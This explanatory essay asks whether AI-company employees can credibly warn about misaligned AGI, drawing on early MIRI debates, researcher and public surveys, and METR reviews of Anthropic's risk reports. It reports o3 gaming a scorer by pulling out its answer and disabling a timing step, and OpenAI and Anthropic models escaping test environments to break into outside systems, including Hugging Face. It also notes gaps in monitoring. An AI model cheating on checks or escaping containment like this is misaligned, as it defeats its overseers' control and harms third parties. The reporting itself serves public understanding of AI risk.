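# Whether technology-company insiders can credibly warn the public about unfriendly AGI, and how to engage them

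## What is the case for relying on insiders to warn about unfriendly AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies are trying to build it, and many researchers, including some at those companies, think it could escape human control. Employees of these companies seem well placed to raise the alarm because they see new systems before the public does, and some of them talk regularly to the executives who decide what to build and release. It is harder to say whether the public can rely on them, since an employee may know of a danger but lack the standing or freedom to speak about it.

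An unfriendly AGI is one whose goals conflict with human welfare and which people cannot correct. Most researchers now use the term "misaligned AGI" instead. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with "human intentions, values, or norms". A weak system can have that propensity as easily as a strong one, so misalignment on its own is not necessarily dangerous.

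METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a small example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a very fast program for a certain calculation. A scoring program would time the work and compare the result with an answer it had already computed. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's code searched the running software for the scorer's answer, returned it, and disabled a step that the timing depended on. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. So o3 cheated even though it could tell what the user intended. METR thought the cheating fairly harmless so far, because it was easy to spot. The fear about AGI is that a system could act against people's intentions in the same way, but without their being able to catch it or switch it off.

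### Who is an insider, and what can one do?

An insider here means a current or former employee, executive or contractor of a company that develops advanced AI. Insiders range from chief executives to contractors who grade a chatbot's answers, and they differ greatly in what they know and how much they have to lose.

Suppose a researcher learns that her company has released a model despite a failed safety test. She can object internally, to her manager or the board. She can report the matter to a regulator, which may have the power to demand documents. She can leak the test results to a journalist or someone else the company has not authorised to see them. She can warn in public that companies are building systems they cannot control, which may rest entirely on published facts. Or she can resign and tell people why, though unlike objecting internally, she can do this only once.

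People often call all five acts whistleblowing, which causes problems. Bengio and colleagues define whistleblowing as a member of an organisation disclosing information about "illegal or unethical activities" within it, whether to authorities or to the public. An engineer who says on the record that AGI could be catastrophic, but reveals nothing secret, discloses no such information. A company may train a risky model legally, with staff who sincerely think it the right thing to do, so an insider's gravest worry can fall outside this definition. A wider definition that suits AI better is disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A public warning that reveals no secrets is not whistleblowing under either definition.

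### Insiders as the people to be warned

The early discussions ran in the opposite direction from today's. Insiders were the ones who needed the warning.

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with unfriendly AGI. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said of the AI developers he had talked to that "they aren't necessarily aware of these issues". One exception was Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that developers ought to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. All of this is Tallinn's impression and is not based on a survey.

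The third person on the call was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic but then outside the industry. He had heard the argument but thought the notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off. A capable scientist might therefore raise no alarm for reasons other than ignorance.

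Could outsiders cure the ignorance, and would it help? In the same year a participant in a workshop on rationality attempted an estimate, in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. The model assumes that a single researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Let A be the chance that someone creates AGI, R the share of researchers whom a hundred good papers on safety would win over, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then lowers the risk of extinction by

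A × R / (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹,

or three chances in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that comes to 21 expected lives per dollar. (The post gives "a little over two", which is an arithmetical slip.) The result was so large that its author distrusted it at once.

Yudkowsky disputed the model's central premise. He replied that anyone can appear concerned, whereas building a safe AGI may take different methods and more skill than building an unsafe one. He argued that persuasion could at most make many researchers retire, and then the next in line would carry on: "All academic persuasion does is buy time". Another commenter objected to the model's random draw, arguing that commercial or military competition rewards projects that trade safety for speed, so careful researchers are more likely than careless ones to finish second.

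Both replies are strong against a plan to win over researchers one at a time, but weaker against a public warning. If a warning leads to a law, the law binds the researcher who spoke and anyone who might replace them.

### The charge of crankery

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, made the plan more concrete in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*. The institute had begun to study scientists who gave up a line of work, or turned to advocacy, because they feared its consequences. Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war. Michael Michaud had resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried about contacting aliens. Paul Berg had joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA while its dangers were still unknown. Muehlhauser hoped to learn why such people had acted,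 and meanwhile to talk to leading researchers whose work bore on AGI, such as Shane Legg, Josh Tenenbaum and Henry Markram. The study had an obvious weakness, since looking only at scientists who acted cannot show how they differed from colleagues who had the same fears and kept working.

The sharpest reply came from a commenter who thought this project could do more harm than any of the institute's others, by "associating the safety concern with crankery". The commenter argued that advanced concepts impress people who do not understand them, but that an expert who catches a writer misusing one will discount everything else the writer believes. The example given was Yudkowsky's attempt to settle a dispute in quantum mechanics with a mathematical measure of simplicity. The commenter thought that even an expert who already feared AI would dismiss people who argued this way as cranks.

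The institute's director, Muehlhauser, gave the charge some support that year. After reading a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's long critique, he granted that its complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing". But the damage was far from total. Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at Google, had already covered the risk in the AI textbook he co-wrote, as commenters pointed out in 2011.

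Others in the 2012 discussion suggested ways around the problem. One was to start with the few researchers who were already sympathetic, let them correct the argument, and ask them how to persuade the rest. The critic replied that this meant collecting evidence from people chosen because they agreed. Another commenter wanted to appeal to the public instead, because organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors. Someone else wondered whether a hostile public would merely push the research into secrecy or make researchers more guarded. Guarded researchers give fewer warnings, which would weaken any plan that depends on insiders.

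### Researchers, presidents and Google

The two camps met in person on 27 October 2013. Karnofsky and Amodei, by then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, spoke with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. The Singularity Institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky urges MIRI to convince working AI researchers that the danger is real, and to get them to be careful and work on the problem.

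Yudkowsky answered with the history of the atomic bomb. To get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, Leo Szilard had to win over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then enlist Einstein, whose letter reached President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would heed such a letter today, and he thought AI much harder to explain to politicians than asteroids or engineered viruses. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, arguing that powerful people will back calls for care once someone says that a technology has implications for national security. Amodei added that the biologist George Church had won $100 million from President Obama, and that NASA took asteroids seriously. MIRI (2014) summarized that Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, "with useful action", while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

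They also disagreed about the danger. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and later, when it has the power, covers the world with pictures of smiling faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a system able to make people smile would need a detailed grasp of what makes them happy. Yudkowsky replied that the system would understand the difference, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. METR's test of o3 supports Yudkowsky on that narrow point, though cheating at a coding exercise is far from the catastrophe he described.

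Three months later Google bought DeepMind, the AGI company that Legg had co-founded, and the argument moved from universities to a corporation. Someone opened a January 2014 forum thread, *Google may be trying to take over the world*, by asking whether anyone had "had a polite word" with the company about killing everyone by accident. Some commenters were reassured by Legg's familiarity with the risks, Tallinn's links to DeepMind, and an ethics board on which DeepMind had reportedly insisted before the sale. One commenter guessed that a Google employee would have to be high in the hierarchy to steer the company, and a Google employee agreed that the average employee was "unlikely to matter".

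The same thread contains a proposal to test the argument on insiders. Google would free its brightest people to talk to MIRI full-time for two weeks, and each would then write a report on whether to take MIRI seriously. A critic compared this to sending the best minds at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, to spend two weeks with an amateur who believed its collider would create a black hole. The proposer answered that the collider had received independent safety reviews, and wished the AI risks MIRI described would get them too.

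### Four premises

Taken together, these exchanges contain most of the case for relying on insiders. It rests on four premises:

1. Insiders understand the danger.
2. They have connections to those who decide.
3. Audiences believe them.
4. They are free enough to speak.

Early debaters disagreed about whether people clever enough to build an AGI would also see its risks. A commenter in 2011 found it implausible that they would not. In the 2014 thread, another participant replied that people can be skilled at one task and blind at another, and that clever people may dismiss the argument for AGI risk because it sounds like the plot of *The Terminator*.

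The Google employee's remark suggests that connections vary with rank. Szilard's case shows that someone without connections can sometimes use another person's, but must first persuade that person.

A critic of MIRI argued in 2014 that if you pitch a bad idea to enough smart people, "some small fraction will believe". A handful of alarmed insiders is therefore weak evidence until we know how many of their colleagues considered the same argument and rejected it. Freedom to speak got the least attention in these exchanges, which were mostly about whether researchers would care and seldom about whether an employer would let them say so.

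The five acts depend on these premises to different degrees. An internal objection requires understanding and access, and it can succeed even if the public never hears of it. A public warning does not require access, but it fails if nobody believes the speaker. Someone who resigns gains some freedom but loses access the same day, and her knowledge of the company's systems starts to go out of date.

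### When the companies issue the warning

Tallinn's remark no longer describes the industry. Amodei doubted in 2011 that the concept of unfriendly AI would apply to anything, but in January 2026 he published a 20,000-word warning about the risks of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Nolan (2026)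 reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government the same month to help build the tools for a slowdown.

On whether people would rally, then, Karnofsky and Amodei judged better in 2013 than Yudkowsky did. The change also alters what an individual insider can add. An Anthropic employee who says only that AGI could be disastrous is now repeating the chief executive. Outsiders still cannot learn from general statements of concern which test a company skipped, what a model did before its release, or whether managers kept a promise about safety. Employees know such details, but many are confidential, so the case for relying on employees now depends less on whether they see the danger than on whether they can disclose what they know.

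## Do people inside AI companies understand the danger better than outsiders?

People can understand the danger of unfriendly AGI in at least three ways. They may know private facts, such as what an unreleased model can do, how it did in safety tests, what incidents the company has had, and why managers decided to carry on. They may have the technical skill to train a large model and work out why it misbehaves. Or they may have good judgment about whether much more capable systems would cause a catastrophe. Employees of frontier AI companies learn some of the private facts. The companies also hire for technical skill, and their staff practise it on the largest models. It is much less clear that working there improves anyone's judgment about a catastrophe that has never happened.

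### Private facts

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company removed some material from the public version but let METR's reviewers read the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models for misbehaviour was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

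This is good evidence that private facts matter, though it comes from a single document. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models help build their successors, it may have less time to find out whether each one is safe. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the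 indicators in the private version.

The number two matters because of a threshold for stronger precautions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on catastrophic risk. The threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning that the company makes two years' worth of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that the public wording would have made harder to guess.

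Outsiders can learn such things too, if a company lets them in. METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all shared internal models and non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

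The companies still control what outside evaluators may repeat. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. So even an employee who had seen all of it might not know what it meant.

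Most employees have not seen all of their company's information about the danger. Anthropic provides for three versions of each risk report: one for the public, one for staff with regular clearance, and a fuller one that goes to "a large number of employees". It may redact even the regular staff version. But when it arranges a full external review, the reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. An outside reviewer can therefore read more of a risk report than an ordinary employee can. Even fewer people know how the company reaches a decision, since the chief executive and one designated officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

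Companies have good reasons to divide up information like this. Anthropic expects keeping very capable AI safe to require stronger internal barriers, partly so that no employee, including the chief executive, can misuse it. But each barrier reduces the number of people who could notice a problem. An engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may know no more about its hidden failures than an outsider who reads the news carefully.

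Sometimes nobody at an AI company knows what its models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had looked for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found only in August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff had been able to read that transcript for seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

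### Technical skill

Technical skill helps insiders interpret private information. An experienced engineer can tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked an ability or because the test was broken. University researchers and independent evaluators have this skill too, but few of them can use it on models as large as the companies' newest.

People can be very good at building AI without having studied how it might escape control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Nearly all were familiar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because they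 help it reach the final one. It is central to the case that AGI could be dangerous. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, a figure that Field's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew somewhat less about the harder concepts in machine learning, so an engineer and a safety researcher may each have reason to think the other is missing something.

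Even skilled employees may misjudge the tools they use every day. Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of its models and cited the answers in a risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and considered the survey weak evidence about risk, because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. (People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Employees can at least check a guess about this year's model against what the model later does, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI catastrophes.

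### Judgment about catastrophe

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, ran large surveys in 2022 and 2023. Field's survey followed in 2025, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on an international survey by University College London. The surveys' questions differ too much to compare the percentages without reading the wording of each.

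| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors of papers at two leading conferences | About 17% | How likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction? | Median 5%; 48% of those who answered said at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at six leading venues | About 15% | Several questions about outcomes as bad as extinction | Between 38% and 51% said at least 10%, depending on the question |
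| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed; 43% also agreed that people generally overstate such risks |
| Karanam | 3,718 researchers in academia, industry and government | Not given | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk; 4.0% named alignment and control |

Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers are mostly not worried about extinction is stronger than the question can support. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about criminals using AI, because that is already happening. The size of each group also depends on how the coder sorts the answers. If no answer fell into both groups, existential risk and alignment together would account for 7.4%, slightly more than jobs (7.1%) and less than misinformation (8.8%). But Karanam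 is right that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use.

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have a strong point about non-response. More than four in five of the researchers contacted did not answer, and those who already cared about AI risk may have been more likely to answer. The wording of the questions also produced inconsistent results. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI, and the median was 10%, even though the second outcome is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The surveys show that many researchers take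 the possibility seriously, but they are not precise enough to show whether one group of experts is more worried than another.

The answers are also dated. In the later of the two surveys, respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the earlier one. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and some of them may well have changed their minds since.

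Field also found that beliefs came in clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risks. They also knew less about safety research. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its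 dangers.

If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading about the danger should raise concern. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, but the experiment may have been too weak to show an effect. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

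Neither Field nor Karanam found that people in industry worry more than academics. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks are overstated, industry staff in Field's sample averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But the sample included at most 18 people from industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship on AI safety. Karanam had far more respondents, and about 3% of those in academia and about 3% of those in industry named existential risk. Industry here includes any company that employs AI researchers, and people at OpenAI or Anthropic might answer quite differently.

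### What one company's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare survey of staff at a frontier AI company. In August 2026, 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

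On average, the staff also thought that by 2030 AI could do 75% of what they currently spent their working hours on, while employed US adults said 28%. Part of that difference must come from the jobs people have. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does well, whereas the public includes nurses and electricians. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because everyone was judging the same event.

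Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. They infer that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI, rather than holding different theories of the labour market. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time needed for the tasks it suits best to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

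That reading is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. People who already expected rapid progress had more reason to apply to Anthropic, and staff who hold shares in the company gain if they are right. The questions were also about capabilities and the economy. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think it will come from an AI that does exactly what people want.

### Do insiders see more, or did the worried apply?

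Many employees of frontier AI companies have publicly asked for a slowdown, so they may worry more than other researchers do. If so, it may be because they see things that others don't. It may also be because people who were already worried chose to work there, some of them to make AI safer.

Employees of an AI company can be much more worried about AGI than outsiders simply because worried people are more likely to join. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and a company with a reputation for safety recruits 15% of them and 5% of the others. It then has 30 worried employees and 40 unworried ones, so 43% of its staff are worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers, even though nobody has learned anything new. A journalist who interviewed the staff might easily conclude that they had learned something frightening inside the company.

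The histories of some leading insiders fit this explanation. Shane Legg knew the arguments about AGI risk well before Google bought DeepMind, and Dario Amodei had discussed them at length years before he co-founded Anthropic. But Amodei's case is less simple, because he changed his mind some time after first hearing the argument. Private information may not have been the reason. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who stayed at a university, also grew much more worried as AI improved, and he could see most of that progress from outside.

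METR's reviews partly support the other explanation, because private evidence lowered the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. But the reviewers still agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. Inside information seems to improve people's knowledge of particular safeguards more than it changes their view of whether AGI will end in disaster. Selection probably explains much of that broader worry, at least at Anthropic, whose founders made safety part of its purpose. It may explain much less at a company that recruits mainly on pay or prestige.

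Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations. They could ask everyone who receives a job offer how likely an AGI catastrophe is, then ask again a year later, whether or not the person accepted. If the worry comes from what people see at work, it should grow more among those who joined than among those who declined. If worried people are instead more likely to join, the two groups should already differ when the offers are made, and the gap should stay about the same. The researchers would also need to keep track of people who resign, because if the most worried employees left, the remaining staff would seem to have become less worried even if nobody had changed their mind.

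Even this would not show that private information changed anyone's mind, because new employees also pick up opinions from their colleagues. To help separate the two effects, researchers could compare employees who were moved to a team with fuller access, for reasons unrelated to their views, with colleagues who kept regular clearance. It would be easier to test outside evaluators. METR's staff could record their estimates of the risk before and after reading a company's private files, then publish both numbers without revealing the files' contents.

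## Are insiders' warnings believed?

A listener who cannot check a warning about AGI has to judge the person who gives it. Psychologists call this judgment source credibility and divide it into perceived competence (whether the speaker knows the truth) and perceived trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell it). An AI engineer may seem competent but untrustworthy if people think she knows a great deal but suspect her of saying whatever suits her employer. They may also wrongly credit her with knowledge of safety tests that she has no clearance to read.

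A warning against the speaker's own interest ought to seem trustworthy. Listeners expect a company's staff to praise its product, so they learn little from praise. If an employee calls the product dangerous and stands to lose money by saying so, sincere belief is a likelier explanation than self-interest. Many warnings about AI are less clear-cut. An executive who says the next model could overpower humanity, for example, is also telling investors that it will be very capable.

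### What a costly warning adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much it can matter what a speaker gives up by warning. A listener multiplies the initial odds that the speaker is sincere by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sincere person is to give this warning than an insincere one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

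Suppose a listener starts at even odds that an executive is sincere, then hears the executive give a warning that also advertises the product. If 50% of sincere executives and 40% of insincere ones would give that warning, the likelihood ratio is 50/40 = 1.25. The odds of sincerity become 1.25 to 1, so the probability rises only slightly, from 50% to 1.25/2.25, or 56%.

Now say the warning would cost the speaker a fortune. Perhaps 20% of sincere people would still give it, but only 2% of insincere ones. The ratio is 10, so the probability that the speaker is sincere rises to 10/11, or 91%. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is an example. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he refused to promise to stop criticising the company, even though this put his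 equity at risk. But if a resignation brings a book contract or a better job at a rival, an insincere person might also find it worthwhile, and the ratio falls.

A listener should not conclude much when someone makes no sacrifice. In the example, 80% of sincere people and 98% of insincere ones keep their money, so seeing someone keep it lowers the probability that they are sincere only from 50% to 45%.

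Giving up a fortune shows that a person is sincere, but it does not make them a better forecaster. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 10%, then becomes certain that a speaker honestly fears one. How far she should move depends on how much more likely people like the speaker are to fear AGI when the danger is real than when it is not. If they are twice as likely, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If they are equally likely to be afraid either way, perhaps because worried people chose to work in AI safety in the first place, her estimate should not change.

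### Distrust of AI companies and fear of AI

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said not so much, and only 3% said a lot. Distrust was already widespread three years earlier, when 82% of voters in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes similar results from surveys on both sides of the Atlantic.

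A person can think a chief executive greedy and still believe him when he admits that his product is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents distrusted the leaders, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore have held both views (74 + 73 − 100). Distrust may even add to the fear, because AI is more alarming when the people building it are untrustworthy.

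Other polls that autumn found the same unease. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In the same survey, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted development to slow but not stop.

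None of these polls shows that insiders' warnings caused the fear. The warnings did reach people, as 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Over the month in which most of those calls came, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, but the poll's margin of error is three points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, before the summer's hacking incidents and the September calls. That question is about daily life rather than extinction, but the result suggests that half a year of warnings did not transform opinion.

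The public's main fear also differs from the one insiders raise most often. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own, which is the only one of the two that resembles unfriendly AGI.

### Competent, but less trusted than other scientists

A survey of what Americans think of AI scientists shows the two parts of credibility separately. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Higher scores in the table are more favourable.

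| Rating | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. They mostly accepted that AI scientists knew their subject, but doubted their honesty and their judgment about side effects. Listing technical credentials therefore adds little to an insider's credibility compared with showing that she has nothing to gain.

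The survey's respondents rated AI scientists as a whole, including those at universities, without first hearing a warning. Someone who gives AI scientists a low rating for building dangerous things might readily believe one who warns of the danger. The ratings also depended little on politics in early 2025, when the survey was done. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Since then, President Trump has opposed a slowdown, and the party gap in the Associated Press poll suggests the subject may be growing more partisan.

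### Famous names and a real incident

Executives' warnings seem to persuade some audiences much more than others. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July the script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

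For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of how OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

This is suggestive, but Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the work. It also changed the script for the August round, openly admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. The incident may therefore not explain all of the difference between the rounds. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which complicates the case for trying to persuade people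 about one.

The incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in a closed environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its side.

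It takes less trust to believe a report of an event like this than to believe a prediction. Hugging Face had announced the break-in about a week before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, so nobody had to take one company's word for it. But the event supports a narrower conclusion than many people drew. OpenAI described models going to extreme lengths to cheat on a test, though the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, may suggest a machine in revolt. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its models. A warning about human extinction still depends on an argument about much more capable systems, and most people will have to take part of that argument on trust.

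### Does the messenger matter?

In one large experiment, it made little difference whether a message about AI came from a scientist or a journalist. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text on AI's effects on the environment. The text was either positive or negative, and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Respondents then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points either way. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger made a clear difference to only one, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge.

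The result is probably weak evidence about insiders. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both messengers drew on the same expertise, and neither had an obvious reason to lie. Energy use is also a more familiar subject than AGI, and readers may give more weight to who is speaking when a claim is strange.

Studies of news coverage hint that trust does matter. In a study described in Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults one article or video each. One of the videos was of Elon Musk. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and some participants may have raised their answer because they guessed what the researcher expected.

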